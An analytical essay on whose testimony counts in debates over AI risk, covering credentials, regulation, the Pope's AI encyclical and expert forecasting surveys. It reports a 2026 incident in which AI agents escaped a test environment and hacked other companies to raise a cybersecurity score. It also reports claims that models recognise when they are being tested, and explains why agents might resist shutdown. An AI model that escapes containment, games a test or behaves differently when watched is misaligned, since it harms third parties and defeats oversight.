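If listeners ignore people outside AI for knowing too little and people inside it for having something to gain, hardly anyone is left. The most advanced models are expensive and often secret, so the people who know them best usually work for the companies that make them. A few people, such as university researchers with no stake in a company, escape both charges, but they haven't seen the unreleased models.

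If the two rules disqualify Coxon and Hinton, they also disqualify sceptics such as LeCun and Sacks. LeCun has a company that will do well if language models disappoint. Sacks told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab," in the post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes. Applying the rules to both sides would leave the public with no testimony to go on, which would be a reason for uncertainty rather than evidence that AI is safe.

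Both objections can still be fair at once, even about the same person. Amodei has predicted that AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He sells the product that is supposed to do it, and he is not an economist. LeCun has said that Amodei knows nothing about labour markets, and he told Axios that people should listen to economists about jobs instead of the heads of AI companies. This is a "stay in your lane" charge against an insider, and it is reasonable when the insider offers a forecast without an argument. But LeCun also went outside his own field in the same interview, when he called the idea that AI would eliminate 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid" and predicted that new jobs would replace the old ones. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quotes the premise behind these claims, that AI is not "qualitatively different"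 from earlier technological revolutions. Economists know a great deal about earlier revolutions, but they need help from people like Amodei and LeCun to judge whether AI resembles them, because that is partly a question about AI.

The two objections become gatekeeping when a critic uses whichever one fits the speaker and never says whose word or what evidence they would accept. A critic who sincerely holds both objections can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker.

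### Evidence that others can check

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is evidence of this kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed testing environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably done it. Hugging Face had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, to its own disadvantage.

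METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and published a report on 26 August, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. Newport accepts that the attack happened but blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and running the agents in a poorly isolated environment, which he compares to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Someone persuaded by Russell would answer that the agents were pursuing a goal in a way nobody had wanted, and that more capable agents would do more damage. The two sides can debate this without considering anyone's financial interests.

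Sacks does not consider METR independent because, he says, it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The objection matters more now that Amodei, citing METR as an example, proposes to give outside evaluators desks and laptops inside the companies. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it. But METR's July case concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, so a tie to Anthropic would be a reason to check whether METR had been too harsh on OpenAI. Evaluators can answer much of the objection by publishing their methods and records so that people with other funding can repeat the work. Governments could also let a sceptic like Sacks choose some of the evaluators.

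Tests can only measure models that already exist, no matter who runs them. Hubinger himself said that the risk from present models was low. He fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, and tests can still check some of the steps towards it. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. Evaluators can check this by giving a model a mixture of tests and ordinary work and counting how often it tells them apart. If Coxon is right, a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and evaluators will need a way round that before anyone relies on their reassurances.

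## Legislators, clergy and the public

Tests can measure how often a model misbehaves, but someone has to decide how much misbehaviour is too much. Legislators make many of these decisions, and voters and clergy try to influence them. Few people in these groups claim to know how AI works, so critics are usually right that they lack technical training, but the two sides disagree about what they would need that training for.

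### Eric Schmidt on who can understand AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was asked on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023 whether AI needed guardrails. He said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", according to Futurism. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said, adding that nobody in the government could get it right. According to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023), he also worried that governments always write early rules "in a restrictive way". He preferred an agreement among the leading companies to avoid a race to the bottom.

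Some of this was true. Hardly anyone outside the companies had seen their unreleased models, and Congress has an embarrassing record with technology. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* cites a 2006 episode in which the senator who chaired the committee responsible for the internet called it a "series of tubes".

But Schmidt's claim was too broad. Jay Obernolte, a member of the House of Representatives, had a master's degree in AI, and his colleague Don Beyer was studying for one in machine learning. "Non-industry person" also describes most university researchers, including Stuart Russell, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google about two weeks earlier.

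Schmidt said other things that year that fit poorly with the interview. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI* (2023) reports that earlier in May he wanted developers, companies and policymakers to set guardrails. Ten days after the interview, Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) quoted him calling AI an "existential risk" and the remedy "a broader question for society". By October, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023), he thought governments would have to lead on regulation, though it would be "tough". He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant that companies know best what AI can do and that society should decide what to allow, which is much easier to defend than what he said on NBC.

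### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Technical knowledge helps in estimating how likely a harm is, but it gives no special authority over what risk is acceptable or who may impose it on others. A surgeon knows better than a patient how often an operation kills, yet still needs the patient's consent.

Suppose an AI system has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as the system's success would be good. Building it is worthwhile on average only if

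1 − *p* > *kp*, or *p* < 1/(1 + *k*).

Two people might both accept an expert's estimate that *p* is 0.5% and still disagree about whether to build the system. One sets *k* at 99, so she would accept any risk below 1% and wants to build it. The other sets *k* at 999, accepts only risks below 0.1%, and refuses. Their disagreement isn't technical, so learning more about neural networks would not help them settle it.

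The formula also adds everybody's gains and losses together, even though a company's owners may collect much of the profit while people who never used its products share the danger. A company that wants to build a superintelligence can't get the consent of eight billion people, so governments have to decide on their behalf.

AI researchers have the same say in that decision as other citizens, but legislators need the researchers' estimates of *p*. A public that wrongly believes *p* is 50% may refuse a risk it would accept if it knew the true figure. A bishop's lack of training is therefore a good reason to distrust his estimate of *p*, but not to ignore his view of *k*.

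### Rules that misfire

Schmidt's argument is strongest as a warning about drafting. A legislature can choose a sensible goal and then write a definition that misses it, because nobody involved understands the technology well enough.

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its main rule covered only chips that reached a set level of computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the computing performance of its restricted A100 but was legal because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also made the H800, a slower-connecting version of its newer H100, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The department dropped the data-speed test in October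 2023.

Schmidt feared rules that restrict too much, while this one restricted too little, but poor technical judgement can cause either mistake. The department had technical staff, so having some expertise in government does not guarantee a sound rule. The people best placed to see the gap worked at Nvidia, which profited from it. Their knowledge gave officials good reason to question them closely before writing the rule, but not to let them write it.

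Legislators already regulate medicine and nuclear power without being experts in either. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works. Congress wrote the requirement, but scientists at the Food and Drug Administration judge the studies, often with advice from outside specialists.

Nuclear regulation separates the two questions even more clearly. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. If that risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, the reactor may add up to 5 in 10 million. Engineers calculate whether a reactor meets the goal, but they can't derive the 0.1% from physics. The commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, had to choose it.

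The political scientist Ian Bremmer pointed to a weakness in the nuclear comparison while interviewing Schmidt for GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*. He said the specialists who developed nuclear weapons knew what was going on, but when he asks why deep learning gets its results, he often hears "We don't know." Regulators therefore can't expect anyone to calculate the risk from a superintelligence as engineers do for a reactor. This makes expert advice less useful to a legislature, but it also weakens Schmidt's claim that only the companies can set the boundaries, since they can't explain their own systems. Congress had already sought such advice in 2018, when it created a commission on AI and national security, which Schmidt chaired.

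### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

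Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed, and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. According to Fortune (2025), Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, evangelical leaders, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. Gizmodo adds the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musicians Will.I.am and Grimes.

Such a list makes it easy to charge that the signatories lack credentials, and some of the coverage made it easier. Transformer's headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, mentions no computer scientist, so anyone who read only that could have taken the statement for a celebrity cause. But the most substantial critics addressed the policy and didn't discuss the celebrities. The blogger Zvi collected the main replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For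 Now*.

Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House after helping to write the Trump administration's AI plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that a ban would need worldwide coordination to work, and feared the power an enforcement body would have. He also asked how existing research could continue if nobody could proceed until they had proved their system safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Russell wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to BreakingNews.ie, but the text calls for a "prohibition", so critics had good reason to read it as a ban.

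The physicist Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that citizens can state a goal without drafting the law, but whoever eventually drafts it will face Ball's question about which research it covers. The chip rule shows how easily a technical definition can go wrong even when it depends on two numbers that anyone can measure, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a system is to superintelligence.

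The statement's two conditions roughly match the two questions about risk. Scientists are the right people to say whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and the public is entitled to say whether it wants one. The ban would stay until both conditions were met, so either scientists' doubts or the public's refusal would be enough to keep it in place.

The word "safely" is ambiguous, however. Zvi, who signed, doesn't think anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe, only that people can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists might all agree that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% and still disagree about whether that is safe. Someone would first have to set a limit, as the nuclear commissioners did for reactors, and the statement doesn't say who should. It also doesn't say which scientists count, though company employees have a stake in the answer and sceptics seldom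 work in AI safety.

The condition about the public also has problems. One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that the statement was an excuse for blocking AI more or less forever. People have often feared inventions that turned out to be useful, so a public veto would sometimes block good ones. A defender can answer that no mobile phone could kill everyone, but then the argument returns to how likely AI is to do so. In the Institute's own polling, 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. The Institute is a campaign group, so its poll needs checking, and answers about an unfamiliar technology may change once people have used it or heard the other side.

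Prince Harry's note for the statement contains a moral claim and what may be a technical one. "The future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it," he wrote, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. He ended with "There is no second chance." If he meant that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, he was taking a side on the most disputed step in Yudkowsky's argument, and his word is no evidence for it. His fame also shouldn't give his view of acceptable risk more weight than anyone else's. Hinton's signature is better evidence about the danger, but this statement, like the one he signed in 2023, leaves out his reasons.

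### Andreessen's reply to the Pope

On Friday 7 November 2025, Pope Leo XIV posted on X asking everyone who builds AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". He wanted systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life", as quoted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Thinks It’s Bigger Than God* (2025). Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had co-written an early web browser, shared the Pope's post that weekend with a picture of a magazine journalist looking sceptically at the actress Sydney Sweeney. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) reports that Andreessen later deleted his own post.

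Andreessen mocked the Pope's message with only a picture. He didn't say that the Pope lacked credentials or give any other reason to find the message ridiculous. He certainly knows more about software than the Pope does, but the Pope had made no technical claim for him to correct.

Andreessen could have used an argument from his earlier manifesto, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted by TORCH, an Oxford University humanities centre). If AI would help to cure diseases, then people who slow it down also impose a risk on others, including patients who never agreed to wait. That is a serious point, but it wouldn't necessarily conflict with the Pope's message, which asked engineers to think morally and didn't ask them to slow down. Andreessen could also have complained that "moral discernment" is too vague to guide an engineer.

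Some who objected to the picture argued no better. One prominent user wrote, "Don't mock the pope." This uses the Pope's rank to discourage criticism, much as Walton warns that people can make anyone who questions an expert look presumptuous. Another said he trusted the Pope far more than Andreessen, which may be sensible but compares the two men rather than their arguments.

### The encyclical of 2026

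Leo returned to the subject on 25 May 2026, when he presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter on church teaching. He called for AI to be "disarmed" and for stronger regulation. The clearest charge that the Church lacked expertise came from Jeremy Nixon, who used to work in Google's central AI laboratory and co-founded AGI House, a San Francisco house where AI researchers meet. He said of the Church, "They couldn't have a position on it, because they don't understand it." The *New York Times* report that quoted him appears in The Spokesman-Review as *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*.

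Leo had already conceded part of this charge. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* quotes him saying at the encyclical's presentation that "we do not possess technical answers" and reports that he did not wish to displace experts. He said he had listened to scientists and engineers before writing. Fortune (2026) notes that he studied mathematics, though that does not amount to knowing how a language model works.

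Nixon's conclusion still doesn't follow. Much of the encyclical is about who should have power over the technology, and a person can have a position on that without being able to build it. Leo says disarming AI means "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". The objection that he lacks technical knowledge relies on that assumption, so it doesn't answer him. *The Grand Humbling*, from an admirer's newsletter called Letters from Leo, points out that he also describes AI's developers as having "only a limited understanding" of how their systems work. Requiring people to understand AI before taking a position on it could therefore disqualify many of Nixon's friends.

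Nixon also criticized the text itself, saying that it resembled the policy papers think tanks and regulators had been circulating for years and lacked a perspective of its own. Readers can check that by comparing the documents, and it is a fair complaint against a church that claims to offer wisdom about human beings. Nixon went outside his own field, however, when he compared AI and its capabilities to the Second Coming, a subject on which the Pope has better training.

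Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, responded on Fox Business the next morning. According to Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for ‘Editorializing’ About AI*, he said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job, and then turned to electricity prices. His objection about the Pope's role was historically weak, because an earlier Pope Leo published *Rerum novarum*, an encyclical on capital and labour in the industrial age, in 1891. The present Pope signed his own encyclical on the anniversary of *Rerum novarum*.

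Most people in the industry made no such charge. In Angelus' *Silicon Valley’s reaction to pope’s encyclical* (2026), Father Philip Larrey, a philosopher who introduces technology executives to church leaders, doubted that the encyclical was "on their radar". Others welcomed it, and *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reported two more endorsements three months later. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation and asked for "informed critics" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Olah was admitting that people who build AI are badly placed to judge themselves, although a company also gains prestige by appearing beside a pope.

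The more serious opponents discussed what Pope Leo had written. David Sacks argued that governments with sweeping power over AI could use it to "censor, surveil and control citizens". This objection is about who should hold power, and raising it requires no theology. According to Common Dreams, the investor Peter Thiel told an audience in Aspen that the Pope was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent". Thiel was implying that the Pope's demands would help China. That would depend on whether China adopted similar limits, and neither an investor nor a pope is an obvious authority on that.

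Technical knowledge bears most directly on what Leo says about the machines. He writes that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and do not know from within what love or friendship means. Olah told the same audience that researchers had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". Ball made a related objection, that Leo avoids the hard questions by saying AI cannot "really" do one thing or another. A critic can fairly ask how the Pope knows this and point to experiments he may have overlooked. But Olah claimed only a functional resemblance. An engineer may find a state that affects a model's behaviour as joy affects a person's and still not know whether the model feels anything.

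## What surveys and forecasting records say about credentials

Anyone who tells people without AI credentials to leave AI to the experts is assuming that the experts know more about its risks, and usually also that they judge those risks more accurately. Knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an economist may know the history of every banking crisis and still not see the next one coming. Researchers have gathered evidence on both assumptions. None of it is strong, but it is a better guide than comparing lists of famous names.

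### What AI researchers know about AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers how well they knew some basic AI safety ideas and what they thought of the danger from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

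Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with different goals will seek similar means. A program that proves theorems and one that runs a port have unrelated goals, but both would fail if someone switched them off, and both could do more with extra computers. If they were capable enough to act on this, each would have a reason to resist being switched off, although nobody had given it that goal. Many arguments that a superintelligence would escape human control rely on this idea.

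| Idea | Area | All respondents who had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Academics who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |
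| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |

Scalable oversight refers to methods people can use to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. A Markov random field is a statistical model of which quantities depend directly on which others.

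Twenty-one percent of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known it a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it too. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match these figures.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers.

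Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. This would support Yampolskiy's complaint that people who build AI are the "wrong experts" on its safety. But the safety researchers rated themselves somewhat less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others did, especially Markov random fields, so each group could accuse the other of lacking relevant knowledge.

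### Other explanations for Field's results

Scepticism could cause the unfamiliarity in Field's correlation, since somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to study it. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do and are also more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean astronomers would believe in it if they learned the terms.

Field took the safety terms from reviews of AI safety research, so the questions favoured people who read that literature. Respondents also rated their own knowledge instead of being tested. Some may have known an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although only 37% said they knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Specialised terms can also be unfamiliar to people in the field that uses them. Among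 the academics, 44% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a term from their own field.

The sample is small, and only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied. Field acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. The occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, which would mean only eight were safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores on the statements about AI are all consistent with seven people answering. Most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's survey. Seven or eight people are far too few to show what safety researchers in general know about machine learning.

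Field also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether ignorance causes scepticism. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any passage. People learn little from five minutes of reading, and with only 87 respondents left, each passage had about 22 readers. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

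A much larger survey, taken by 2,778 people, is some evidence against it. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked respondents in 2023 how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, those who answered "very little" or "a little" gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. If not having studied the subject made researchers dismiss the danger, their figure should have been lower. The two surveys could both be right, though, because thinking about a subject is different from knowing its technical terms.

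These surveys show that someone can have a successful career in AI without studying the arguments about its risks. When Etzioni called distinguished AI researchers "the people who should really know" in 2016, he assumed knowledge that their careers didn't guarantee. It is reasonable to ask a sceptical professor which of the arguments he has read, as long as one asks a worried professor the same question.

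### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either specialists in relevant fields or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Superforecasters do not need credentials in the subjects they forecast, so the tournament compared credentials with a forecasting record as reasons for trusting someone.

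The groups disagreed most about AI. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

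Superforecasters could explain their disagreement with specialists by saying that people choose to specialise in a danger because they already believe in it, while specialists could reply that superforecasters don't understand the technology. A record of correct predictions might help to settle which is right.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI, climate technology and weapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that specialists answering questions in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

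The specialists did better on the AI questions. Three of the four were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability specialists had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
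|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to one question, the averages favour the specialists by only about 2.5 to 1. The true figure is probably closer to 2.5 to 1.

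The climate results are another reason for caution about crediting the specialists' better AI forecasts to deeper knowledge. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both cases the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters, as they had with AI. Optimism about technology would have helped them on the AI questions and hurt them on these, so it could also explain their better results on AI.

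The Institute also compared individual participants with two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue, and the participants beat neither. Such rules suit many of the questions, which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A good score on these questions may therefore show little more than a habit of expecting the world to stay much as it is. That habit is useful for most forecasts but gives little guidance about an event that has never happened before.

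These results don't show that people without credentials forecast better than experts. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median of the tournament's participants, at roughly the third percentile. Some of that gap may come from effort, since participants had spent months discussing the questions. But the superforecasters who matched the specialists had been selected for their accurate predictions.

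### Why accuracy over three years may not carry over

The Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. Sceptics therefore can't cite the superforecasters' records as proof that 0.38% is right, nor can people worried about AI use the specialists' better guesses about MATH to support the specialists' estimate of 3%.

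This is less surprising given what the questions tested. Forecasting benchmark scores tests someone's judgement of how fast AI will improve, but forecasting extinction also requires judging whether people could control much more capable systems, and nobody has a track record on that. Someone who expected AI to improve rapidly at mathematics and also expected people to keep it under control would have done well on the benchmark questions while giving a very low chance of extinction.

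Waiting won't help much either. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the estimates of 3% and 0.38% equally likely to be right, and that humanity then reaches 2100 without AI causing its extinction. That outcome was likely on both estimates, so it changes the odds in favour of the higher one only by a factor of

(1 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.0038) ≈ 0.974.

Seventy-eight years of survival would barely distinguish the two estimates, even though they differ by a factor of eight. The chance that the higher one was right would fall from 50% to about 49.3%. People can learn more by watching for steps towards a catastrophe, such as AI systems resisting correction, but then they are back to evaluating arguments about those steps.

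### How widely people with credentials disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award and have very similar credentials, but their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. The list relies on secondary sources, and people define catastrophe differently, some counting only extinction and others including a permanent loss of human power. But Bengio's figure is more than 2,000 times LeCun's, and different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

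Other researchers disagree almost as much. In December 2024 AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey, inviting people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (September 2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 people included in the analysis. The median estimate for the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more.

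In a sample of that size, a journalist could find more than 350 published researchers who would say that the chance is at least one in four, and about as many who would say that it is at most one in a hundred. Readers therefore learn very little about the risk from the phrase "an AI researcher says". Both sides can also quote the same people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from human-level machines more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists, about a third of all respondents, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

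Researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, one would expect the dates to be close, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If researchers had a firm basis for predicting when AI will do human work, their answers would not depend so much on how the work was described.

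The surveys may also miss some of the best-informed people. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results came out, so they predate the models that alarmed Jacob Coxon and his colleagues. Conversely, people already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts answered that its invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. That makes a large bias less likely, but the views of the people who never replied remain unknown.

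Portfolio also reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because people can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else. But it suggests that an estimate of 10% on a questionnaire may not guide a researcher's everyday work.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

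The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a question about whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts thought the chance was at least 81%, and another quarter thought it was 30% or less.

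In the panel's 2025 results, the median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists the same question in 2026, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. This was the first time it had gathered updates on a question from the panel's first round. Asking again can show whether panellists change their minds as AI improves.

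The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the experts thought that AI that generates text and pictures could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The heads of AI companies expect much more progress than the median expert does. The tournament's specialists underestimated AI on all four benchmark and Olympiad questions. If the panel's experts are making the same mistake, the company heads may be closer to the truth about speed, even though they have the most to gain from saying that progress is fast. Anyone can check this part of the dispute, since benchmark scores are public.

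The Forecasting Research Institute itself made a mistake in an early report on the panel. It described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The report then presented their answers as the probabilities they gave to each scenario. A panellist who thought rapid progress very unlikely might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it, and would therefore answer 25%. Readers of the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* raised the problem on an online forum, and one, writing as titotal, published a full explanation. Readers could see that the objection was correct without knowing titotal's qualifications, and the Institute revised its report.

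### Choosing between experts who disagree

Hanania asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers, since the field "can't agree on anything". In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel out. A reader who wants a number is therefore better off with the median of a large survey than with the opinion of one Turing laureate. But if most researchers share a mistake, such as misjudging how easy it is to control an AI system, the median will reflect it too. AI Impacts itself doesn't claim that its forecasts are highly reliable.

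How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on the decision. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, because both are far too high. That is right for someone who would refuse any risk above 1%, and the tournament specialists' 3% leads to the same answer. The superforecasters' 0.38% falls below that limit, so whether to believe them affects what such a person should do. Another reader pointed out that some forecasters may give low estimates because they assume governments will regulate AI. It would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to regulate.

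Prominent people seldom keep the forecasting records that would help most. An analyst at the forecasting company FutureSearch found that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. Gary Marcus is an exception because he has put terms and dates on some of his. Without such predictions, listeners have to go by a speaker's title, even when the speaker has been talking about the future of AI for decades.

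More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and the Institute can then check whether people who forecast well over eight years see long-term risks differently from those who forecast badly. One of these questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Specialists put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.
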